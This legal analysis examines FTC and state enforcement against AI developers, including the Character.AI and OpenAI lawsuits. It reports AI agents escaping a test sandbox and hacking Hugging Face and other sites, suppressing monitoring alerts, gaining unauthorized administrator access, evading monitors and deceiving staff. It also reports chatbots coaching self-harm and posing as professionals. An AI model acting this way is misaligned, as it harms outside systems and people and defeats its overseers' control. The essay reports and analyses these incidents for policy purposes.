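The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was injured. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. A developer that calls an untested model safe can therefore break the law even if the model turns out to be safe.

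A developer's statement that it "cares deeply about safety" is probably too vague to be deceptive, because nobody could check it. A developer might instead say that outside experts tested its model and found that it doesn't help novices make biological weapons. That claim is specific enough to test, and it is probably deceptive if the experts found that the model helped somewhat, or if the company retrained the model after they had left. Materiality would be the hardest element to prove, since few people choose a chatbot for its record on bioweapons. A claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers is much easier to attack, because parents care about it and would reasonably take it to mean that the company had checked whether the chatbot coaches children in self-harm. Small print saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would not correct that impression.

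The FTC has used this test on AI products. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detect weapons. A student had got a seven-inch knife past one of the scanners and stabbed a classmate. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although testing found it was 53% accurate on general writing. These claims were easy to check against a test result or a known failure. A claim that a frontier model is safe would be harder to check because there is no agreed measure of safety.

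### The unfairness test

Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if:

1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

An unfairness claim does not depend on what the company said about its product. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairness for using facial recognition without reasonable precautions, such as testing its accuracy, and said the system had wrongly flagged thousands of shoppers as likely thieves. Rite Aid had not promised those shoppers that the system was accurate. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required a testing and monitoring programme for any similar system after that.

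The injured people don't have to be the company's customers either. Neovi ran a website that let anyone create a check drawn on any bank account without proving they owned it, and fraudsters used it heavily. In 2010 a federal appeals court held Neovi liable for an unfair practice, even though the fraudsters chose to commit the crimes and the victims had never visited the site. This is probably the best precedent for a case about criminal misuse of a model. A hospital can't avoid an attack by someone else's AI agent, so the second element would be easy to prove.

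Although hundreds of millions of people find chatbots useful, the agency may still be able to meet the third element, because it doesn't have to show that the world would be better off without the model. It can define the practice narrowly, as releasing the model without a particular safeguard, and then ask what consumers gained from the safeguard's absence. They may have gained a slightly cheaper or less irritating chatbot.

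The word "likely" in the first element is a bigger obstacle for catastrophic risks. The FTC has argued that a significant risk of serious harm is enough. A federal appeals court doubted this in 2016, in a case about data security at LabMD, a medical laboratory, and said it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. A 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, which would justify very expensive precautions under Learned Hand's formula, even though the accident is not "likely" in ordinary English.

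### From a document demand to a consent order

An FTC investigation usually becomes serious when the agency sends a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers or sworn testimony. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Most companies negotiate over deadlines and search terms instead.

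The staff then recommend closing the case, settling it or suing. The FTC can sue only if a majority of the commissioners vote that they have "reason to believe" the company broke the law and that a case would be in the public interest. It can bring the complaint before its own administrative judge or, if it wants an injunction, go to federal court.

Most companies settle. In the usual administrative settlement, the FTC publishes its complaint and a proposed consent order together, takes public comments for 30 days and then makes the order final. The company generally doesn't admit to breaking the law, but it must follow the order, keep records and report on its compliance. An order usually lasts 20 years, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. Data security orders often require an outside assessor to inspect the company every two years.

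Enforcement becomes expensive for a company when it violates an existing order. The FTC set the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation in January 2025, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. At that rate, a single violation that lasts a year costs about $19.4 million, a small sum for a large developer. But a court can also count violations by the number of people affected, which can make the total very large. Facebook paid no penalty when it signed a consent order on privacy in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

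A consent order can use a case about past conduct to impose duties that apply before any future harm occurs. If the FTC settled with a developer over a false safety claim, the order could require tests before each release, and the agency could later punish the developer for skipping a test without showing that this hurt anyone.

An FTC order has to be specific. In 2018, an appeals court threw out the agency's order against LabMD because it required the company to have a reasonable security programme without specifying what it should do or stop doing. The FTC can copy an encryption requirement from an industry standard, but it would struggle to write an equally precise order about keeping an AI agent under control, because the researchers who build these agents disagree about which methods work.

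### Why the FTC often can't collect money or write rules

For decades the FTC went straight to federal court and asked judges to make companies give up their profits or repay their customers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the section of the FTC Act the agency had relied on lets courts issue injunctions but not order these payments. The decision overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender.

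The agency can still obtain money, but in narrower circumstances. It can seek penalties for violations of an existing order, a formal rule or certain statutes, such as the one that protects the data of children under 13. It can also win repayment for consumers after a full administrative case, if it then persuades a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That route can take years. A developer will therefore often face no federal fine for its first misleading safety claim to adults.

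The FTC could avoid some of these problems with a rule that defined unfair practices in AI development. But in 1975 Congress made such rules hard to write. The agency has to give advance notice, show that the practice is widespread, analyse the costs and hold hearings if people ask for them. Even its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, a practice with few defenders, took more than two years. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down another rule, which would have made subscriptions easier to cancel, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis. An AI rule that took two years to write would probably describe models no longer in use.

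### The FTC's AI investigations

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to answer questions about companion chatbots. The agency asked how they made money from users' attention, how they tested for harm to children before and after release, and what they told parents. These were study orders, which the FTC can issue without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The FTC can use what it learns from a study to open a case, but studies can be slow. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

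Three months later the FTC cancelled one of its own AI orders. Rytr sold a writing tool that could turn a few keywords into a detailed customer review, including details that the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. In 2024 the agency said that the tool gave customers the means to deceive people, and it issued a 20-year order barring Rytr from selling a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a tool with legitimate uses isn't illegal just because someone might commit fraud with it. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review orders that burdened AI innovation. Ferguson was chairman by December 2025, when the FTC set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the complaint hadn't alleged facts that amounted to a violation.

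Ferguson had a point about the evidence. The FTC could show that Neovi's customers had committed fraud on a huge scale, but in its complaint against Rytr it did not identify any fake reviews that had misled shoppers. The reversal suggests that the current FTC will not call a model unfair because of what criminals could do with it. That rules out most cases about bioweapons, at least until someone uses a model to make one.

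In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened an investigation that came to involve incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 14, the agency sent civil investigative demands to both companies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. These topics fit the deception test well because the marketing materials contain the company's claims and the incident records can show whether those claims were true.

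On October 26 the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony is useful because executives have to answer questions about what they knew, and can't just hand over more documents. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint against either company.

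The incidents did not clearly violate consumer protection law. OpenAI does not mislead ChatGPT subscribers when its agent breaks into someone else's website. The FTC could allege that the company advertised its agents as secure while knowing that its safeguards were failing, but it would need to find such an advertisement. It could also call poor containment an unfair practice. The owners of the hacked websites could not have avoided the break-ins, and the agency has long treated small businesses as consumers. However, the damage has been slight so far, and an unfair practice must cause substantial injury or be likely to cause it.

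Politics could also decide the outcome. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which deals with AI incidents. Curi writes that in October the force announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. The FTC would have had to go through its slow rulemaking procedure to issue such a mandate as a rule. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for its executives' testimony appears to confirm this. This evidence is thin, because OpenAI received the same sort of document demand and people elsewhere also have to testify. But the FTC has canceled an order to suit one White House policy, so it could presumably drop an investigation to suit another.

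Some federal regulators have stronger powers over particular products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of self-driving cars with a safety defect and requires companies to report their crashes. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million for omitting from its crash reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep software that diagnoses disease off the market until the manufacturer shows that it is safe and effective. These duties can apply before a product causes harm, but they depend on what the product is for. A developer that sells a general-purpose model and does not market it for diagnosis can mostly avoid the FDA's rules, even if millions of people ask the model about their symptoms. Neither regulator can tell a developer how to train or contain its model.

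### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

State attorneys general have fewer staff than the FTC, but in some ways they have stronger enforcement powers. Many can win penalties for a first violation, and they can sue without a commission vote. Their statutes are also mostly unaffected by the December 2025 executive order, which targeted state AI laws rather than general bans on deceiving customers.

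In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging violations of the state's consumer protection, privacy and related laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), written by lawyers at O'Melveny, a firm that advises companies facing such cases, calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. Among other things, Kentucky alleges that the company told parents and children that Character.AI was safe and suitable for minors, and did not disclose that its characters could assure a child that they were real. Some characters carried labels such as "psychologist" and "doctor".

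Kentucky also makes allegations that would be serious even if the company had never advertised. It says that age checks and content filters were easy to get around, that the characters drew minors into sexual conversations, and that the app did not notify one child's parents or direct her to help when she mentioned intending to kill herself about 50 times. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations.

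Character.AI's best defense is that it barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, two months before Kentucky sued, and introduced new age checks. Those changes may reduce the need for an injunction but don't necessarily remove it, because a court can forbid a company to resume what it has stopped. The company could also still face penalties for its earlier conduct. No court appears to have ruled on Kentucky's claims. In October 2026 the state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, released the unredacted complaint, according to BriefTea's *Kentucky Unredacts Character.AI Lawsuit*.

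That same month Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but not a government's suit to enforce public safety or consumer protection law. Kentucky can still seek an injunction and a judgment that sets the penalty. But it has to claim the money alongside the other creditors, and a penalty is a weak deterrent for a company that has already run out of cash.

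The states therefore turned to the sale of the business. On October 14, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said that the chatbots had posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to use illegal drugs. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the filing was a notice reserving the states' rights, not yet a formal objection. It was still a clever move, because a buyer can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the safety problems. Any safety terms the court writes into a sale will bind a new owner that no state has sued.

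### The states against OpenAI

A group of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, days after the company filed to go public. The subpoena covered a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) describes it as part of an investigation into the safety of ChatGPT's users. The subpoena presumably rested on the states' consumer protection statutes, which typically let an attorney general demand documents before suing. At that stage the states had not accused OpenAI of anything or asked a court to act. OpenAI said that it would engage constructively with them and that it already predicted users' ages and gave parents tools to supervise their children. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and got no reply. It isn't clear whether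 the suits that followed in October grew out of this investigation.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. The states coordinated their suits. They share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. Filing separately costs more, but each attorney general can rely on that state's own statute, and a defeat in Iowa would not bind a judge in Montana. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

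Each of the states suing OpenAI accuses it of violating the state's consumer protection law and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, the states' main consumer protection theory is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Iowa says that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. The suits also cover OpenAI's runaway agents, according to Campbell (2026), in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, so they extend well beyond the subject matter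 of the social media cases.

The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Novak Jones, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*). That demand is not strongly linked to misleading advertising. A judge who finds that OpenAI lied about teenagers' safety can order it to stop lying, and perhaps to fix the safeguards it lied about, but would need another reason to control its research.

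OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has industry-leading protections for young people and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures don't address the complaint, because a product can be harmless for most teenagers and still be deadly for a few, and the average doesn't show what happens to the few who talk to it all night.

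The company also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is self-serving but partly right, because a settlement with OpenAI wouldn't bind Google or xAI, and a worried teenager can easily change chatbots. But a company bound by expensive safety terms has a reason to want its competitors bound by them too. Levy reports that soon after Meta settled, it urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

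Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on October 23 in a state court in Collin County. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, is using two statutes, including the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. In February, Bracewell and Syed (2026) observed in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that Paxton was applying this act well beyond traditional consumer protection, and the OpenAI suit fits that description. Texas alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust, that it is unreliable although OpenAI claims otherwise, and that OpenAI failed to warn people of its dangers.

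The second statute is the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act, or SCOPE Act. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, it forbids companies from sharing or selling a minor's personal data without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents tools to manage the child's privacy settings. Texas says that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't check users' ages, that the paid version asks for them but doesn't verify the answer, and that OpenAI doesn't confirm who a child's parents are. This claim may be weaker than it looks, because the act covers services that let users interact socially with one another, and most people use ChatGPT to talk to the chatbot rather than to other users.

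In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Texas is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation of the deceptive practices act. If a court counted 100,000 misled Texans as one violation each, the maximum would be $1 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender assets, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas, and release no new model to Texans until a court-approved evaluator has reviewed its safeguards and agreed to the release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The last demand resembles a licensing law, but a single county judge would oversee it.

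OpenAI responded much as it had to the eight states, adding that governments have an important role in setting safety standards. Critics could also question Paxton's choice of target. Klibanoff (2026), in *Texas Attorney General Sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that Elon Musk, who owns a rival chatbot and has fought OpenAI in court, gave nearly $200 million to support Paxton's Senate campaign, and that Texas has taken no action against Musk over scandals involving his chatbot. This doesn't make the allegations false, but public enforcement depends on a few elected officials, who can decide which dangers to ignore.

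As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI violated the law in the Texas case or in any of the eight others.

### Does this punish promises more than danger?

Deception law might lead lawyers to advise AI developers to say less about the safety of their products. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous chatbots. One publishes its test results, describes its safeguards and tells parents that the product is suitable for teenagers, while the other publishes nothing and calls its chatbot experimental. If both chatbots coach a child in self-harm, an agency has an obvious deception case against the first company and a much harder one against the second.

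The cases so far support the worry. The eight states, Texas and Kentucky all rely heavily on what the company told the public. Florida's complaint against OpenAI opens with a screenshot of the company's own parental control policy, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). California's complaint also attacks OpenAI's safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Outsiders learn much of what they know about frontier models from documents that developers chose to publish, and they would lose some of that information if developers published less to avoid liability.

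The unfairness test is the main reply, and the International Harvester case shows how it works. The company sold tractors whose fuel caps could come loose and spray burning gasoline over the driver. It knew about the problem for years but did not warn its customers properly. In 1984 the FTC's commissioners held that this silence was not deceptive, because the company had not made a misleading claim and the accidents were very rare. But they held that it was unfair, because a few people had suffered terrible burns, they couldn't have protected themselves from a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost little.

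The same reasoning would apply to a developer that publishes nothing. If it knows from its own tests that its chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, and it neither fixes the problem nor tells anyone, it may have committed an unfair practice even though it made no public claims. Its silence could even strengthen the case against it, since parents can't avoid a danger that the company has kept secret.

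This seems to me a good answer in principle and only a partial one in practice.

 

An agency can prove deception by comparing a company's advertising with the facts. Unfairness requires more proof, because the agency must show that people were injured, that they couldn't have avoided the injury, and that the injury outweighs the product's benefits. A blunt warning helps the company argue that the injury was avoidable, since someone who has read that a chatbot is dangerous can choose not to use it. That defence should fail for young children, and it doesn't help the company when a user attacks strangers, because they couldn't avoid the harm by choosing not to use the chatbot.

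Some attorneys general can't use the unfairness test. The Texas act lets the attorney general sue over false, misleading or deceptive practices but has no general ban on unfair ones. This is probably why Texas frames so many of its allegations as deception, such as its claim that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". Under such a statute, a company that makes fewer promises about safety may have fewer legal obligations.

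Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 stop a large developer from saying nothing, but they also give it a reason to promise little.

Neither test works well for a model used only inside the laboratory, such as those behind the coding agents that tried to deceive OpenAI's staff. An agency could act if OpenAI had told its customers that such deception didn't happen. Otherwise it would have to argue that the agents were likely to hurt consumers later, a kind of prediction that the appeals court in LabMD's case was reluctant to accept.

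## Lawsuits that ask courts to control model development

The plaintiffs in three 2026 lawsuits want judges to control how companies build and test models, including models that no customer has used. California and Florida have each sued OpenAI, and a group of nonprofits has sued five developers. All three suits include consumer protection and public nuisance claims. The nuisance claims matter most for conduct inside the laboratory, because a company can create a nuisance without making a misleading claim about its product. As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have decided whether any of these developers broke the law.

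### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security test on unreleased models inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should have kept them off the public internet. Agents running on those models got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

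In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The two sides seem to agree on the basic facts of the break-in, but they disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it and how open the company has been since.

| | What OpenAI has acknowledged or said | What California alleges |
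|---|---|---|
| The escape | Its agents left the sandbox and hacked Hugging Face | The sandbox was flawed, and OpenAI knew the models were dangerous |
| Foreseeability | The incident was unprecedented | OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade |
| Detection | It found out from Hugging Face (the state's summary of OpenAI's account) | It ignored or missed signs of an escape in the preceding weeks |
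| OpenAI's own systems | Agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts | Experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems |
| Conduct since July | It published technical and independent reports, notified victims and strengthened safeguards | It withheld details from state investigators |

California also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. So far, the state's account is the only public evidence of this admission. OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the figure in the parts of its statement that reporters quoted. The count is also a poor measure of severity, since an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that breaks into a health database could each count as one incident.

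Florida cites a much larger number, from an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) explains that these include many kinds of bad behavior, such as bypassing guardrails and trying to evade monitors, and that most of those investigated so far caused no known real-world harm. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other.

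Outsiders have trouble checking either one. Jones reports that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain."

### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. On November 16 he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. Jones calls this the first state suit over the cyberattacks.

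Bonta's first claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and then broke its own policies. He also objects that the company removes safeguards from its models during training and testing. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a tester can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to hack. But without those safeguards, the public depends on the sandbox and the people watching it, both of which failed in July.

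The second claim is public nuisance. Bonta says OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. He points to later attacks on code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health data.

Bonta wants an injunction, restitution for people and organizations that lost money, OpenAI's profits from the risky practices, and civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities he sued would owe a total of $400,000, a negligible amount for a company this size. Counting misleading statements could produce far larger penalties. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had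 counted misleading marketing materials individually. Even so, the injunction is the part of the case most likely to change how OpenAI works.

OpenAI replied, in a statement Smalley quotes, that Bonta seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the major labs have found. It listed the reports and safeguards in the table above and said it would keep working with Bonta's office on standards for the whole industry. The reply is probably true, but it is a weak defence. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The owners pointed out that few tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

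The case is only weeks old. OpenAI will probably ask the judge to dismiss it before anyone exchanges evidence.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1 in rural Highlands County, which has about 100,000 people. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's consumer protection statute, and the others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Nearly all the alleged facts concern ChatGPT's users. Uthmeier says ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children, while OpenAI advertised it as safe.

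OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, and Uthmeier asked for it to be returned to state court (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). One of his consumer protection counts relies on a federal children's privacy law, which gave OpenAI an argument for keeping the case in federal court. In September the court sent the case back to state court. It held that a state claim does not become federal by relying on a federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Complete preemption is a narrow doctrine about which court hears a case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law blocks some of Florida's claims.

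On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
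- change the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged

His evidence for the first demand includes the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. He also argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed the restraint he is requesting. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote, and Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. But a company can support a law that slows all developers without agreeing to an order that slows only itself. OpenAI responded that it wanted policies for the whole industry, as it later told the eight states.

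Uthmeier's June complaint is also a problem for his motion. Courts generally grant a temporary order only if they could make the same kind of order permanent at the end of the case. In June he requested permanent orders on ChatGPT's marketing, its handling of children's data and the other practices he described, but not a halt to new models. He mentioned human extinction in the count on defective design, as a danger that outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. He can point out that he also accused OpenAI of designing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing, but an experimental model in a laboratory isn't ChatGPT, so he may have to amend the complaint. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

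### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports that they want an order barring the companies from further developing products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Like Bonta, they rely on public nuisance and California's law against unfair business practices. They cite escapes from test environments, attacks on government websites, and warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk that AI could destroy civilization.

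Suing five developers addresses the complaint that OpenAI is being singled out, but private plaintiffs face obstacles that an attorney general does not. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023, California's supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and money to respond to a threat, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it.

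Public nuisance is a harder claim for the nonprofits. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in a different way from everyone else. If a road is blocked, for example, a shopkeeper who loses customers can sue, but an annoyed driver can't. The rule makes sense in that case but works badly for human extinction, which would injure everyone in the same way. The nonprofits may therefore have to rely on a smaller, more ordinary injury.

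Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No court appears to have ruled on it.

### Lead paint, opioids and runaway agents

Public nuisance began as a way to stop people from blocking roads and polluting rivers. In California, a public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people at once, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The main remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance or paying to clean it up. The state can often win without proving that the defendant broke a statute.

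The lead paint litigation is the best precedent for Bonta. Santa Clara County sued paint companies in 2000, and other California cities and counties joined. The companies or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes even though they knew it poisoned people. The companies argued that the sales were lawful at the time and that owners had let the paint decay. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the hazard. An appeals court upheld the finding of nuisance in 2017 but limited the cleanup to houses built before 1951. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the suit began.

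Oklahoma tried the same theory against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. A judge ordered the company to pay $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court threw out the judgment in 2021. It held that making and selling a lawful product rarely violates a right shared by the public, that a manufacturer loses control of a product after selling it, and that nuisance liability could go on forever. A California judge rejected another opioid case the same month, because local governments had not shown how many improper prescriptions the drugmakers' marketing had caused. The theory was still useful to the states, since drug companies, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle opioid claims across the country.

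The Oklahoma court's point about control doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI hadn't sold the experimental agents to anyone and was supervising them, or should have been. Causation is also simpler than it was with opioids, since no doctor, pharmacist or patient stood between OpenAI's test and the break-in. Florida's original claims look much more like Oklahoma's, because they concern a lawful product that the public uses at home. A Florida appeals court has already rejected a nuisance suit against gun makers because they didn't control the guns after selling them.

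Bonta's hardest task may be to identify the public right. Hugging Face has a private right to keep intruders off its servers, but 80 break-ins that each violate a private right don't obviously violate a public one. He can argue that computer networks are now like roads, which everyone has to use and nobody can inspect for themselves. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. This seems economically right, because OpenAI can fix one sandbox more cheaply than every hospital can prepare for an attack by an escaped agent.

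None of these incidents has caused mass harm, but courts can issue an injunction against a nuisance that is only threatened. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the owner of a hazardous waste site in the village of Wilsonville to close it and dig up the chemicals, even though the owner had state permits and no disaster had happened. Experts had testified that the chemicals could react, explode and leak. The court said that judges need not wait for a substantial injury to happen if it is highly probable.

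It would be hard to convince a judge that an AI catastrophe is highly probable, since experts disagree so widely about the odds. Justice Howard Ryan of the Illinois court thought the requirement was too strict, and wrote that a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. This rule is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence, and anyone worried about human extinction should want courts to adopt it. But Ryan was writing only for himself, and in another state, so his opinion isn't binding.

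### Stopping a developer before trial

The lead paint case took so long that a similar one against OpenAI would outlast many generations of models. A temporary injunction can take effect within months or even days, but the plaintiff has to persuade the judge without a full trial. In Florida the plaintiff must show:

1. a substantial likelihood of winning the case,
2. likely irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment could not undo,
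3. no adequate alternative, such as damages, and
4. that the order would serve the public interest.

Federal courts use a similar test but also compare the hardship to each side. In 2008 the US Supreme Court applied it to Navy sonar exercises that environmentalists said would harm whales, and held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough.

Courts in some states make it easier for the government to get an injunction. Florida courts have presumed irreparable harm when the government enforces a law that protects the public. In California, if a government is reasonably likely to win under a statute that authorizes injunctions, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. Bonta does not appear to have asked for a temporary injunction yet,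 but he could use this presumption if he does.

Uthmeier needs to show a harm that is both likely and irreparable. He should be able to show that another break-in is likely, because OpenAI's agents have broken out repeatedly, but the damage would probably be small and OpenAI could compensate the victim. A catastrophe would be irreparable but is much harder to prove likely. His best candidate may be a harm between these two, such as an agent disabling a hospital's computers for a day. Patients could die, and the recent break-ins make such an incident easier to believe.

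OpenAI also weakened the case for urgency when it announced, shortly before the motion, that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards and "alignment improvements". If OpenAI isn't training the models, an order against training them would protect nobody for now. Uthmeier can reply that OpenAI can end the pause without anyone outside the company agreeing that the safeguards are good enough.

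Courts also weigh the damage a mistaken order would do. A developer that has to stop for a year could lose its lead to competitors, and its customers would lose any benefits the new models might have brought. Private plaintiffs in California must usually post a bond to compensate the defendant if an injunction turns out to be wrong, while the government is exempt. A bond for a halt at five of the richest AI developers could cost billions of dollars. The nonprofits almost certainly can't afford that, so they probably need to win at trial.

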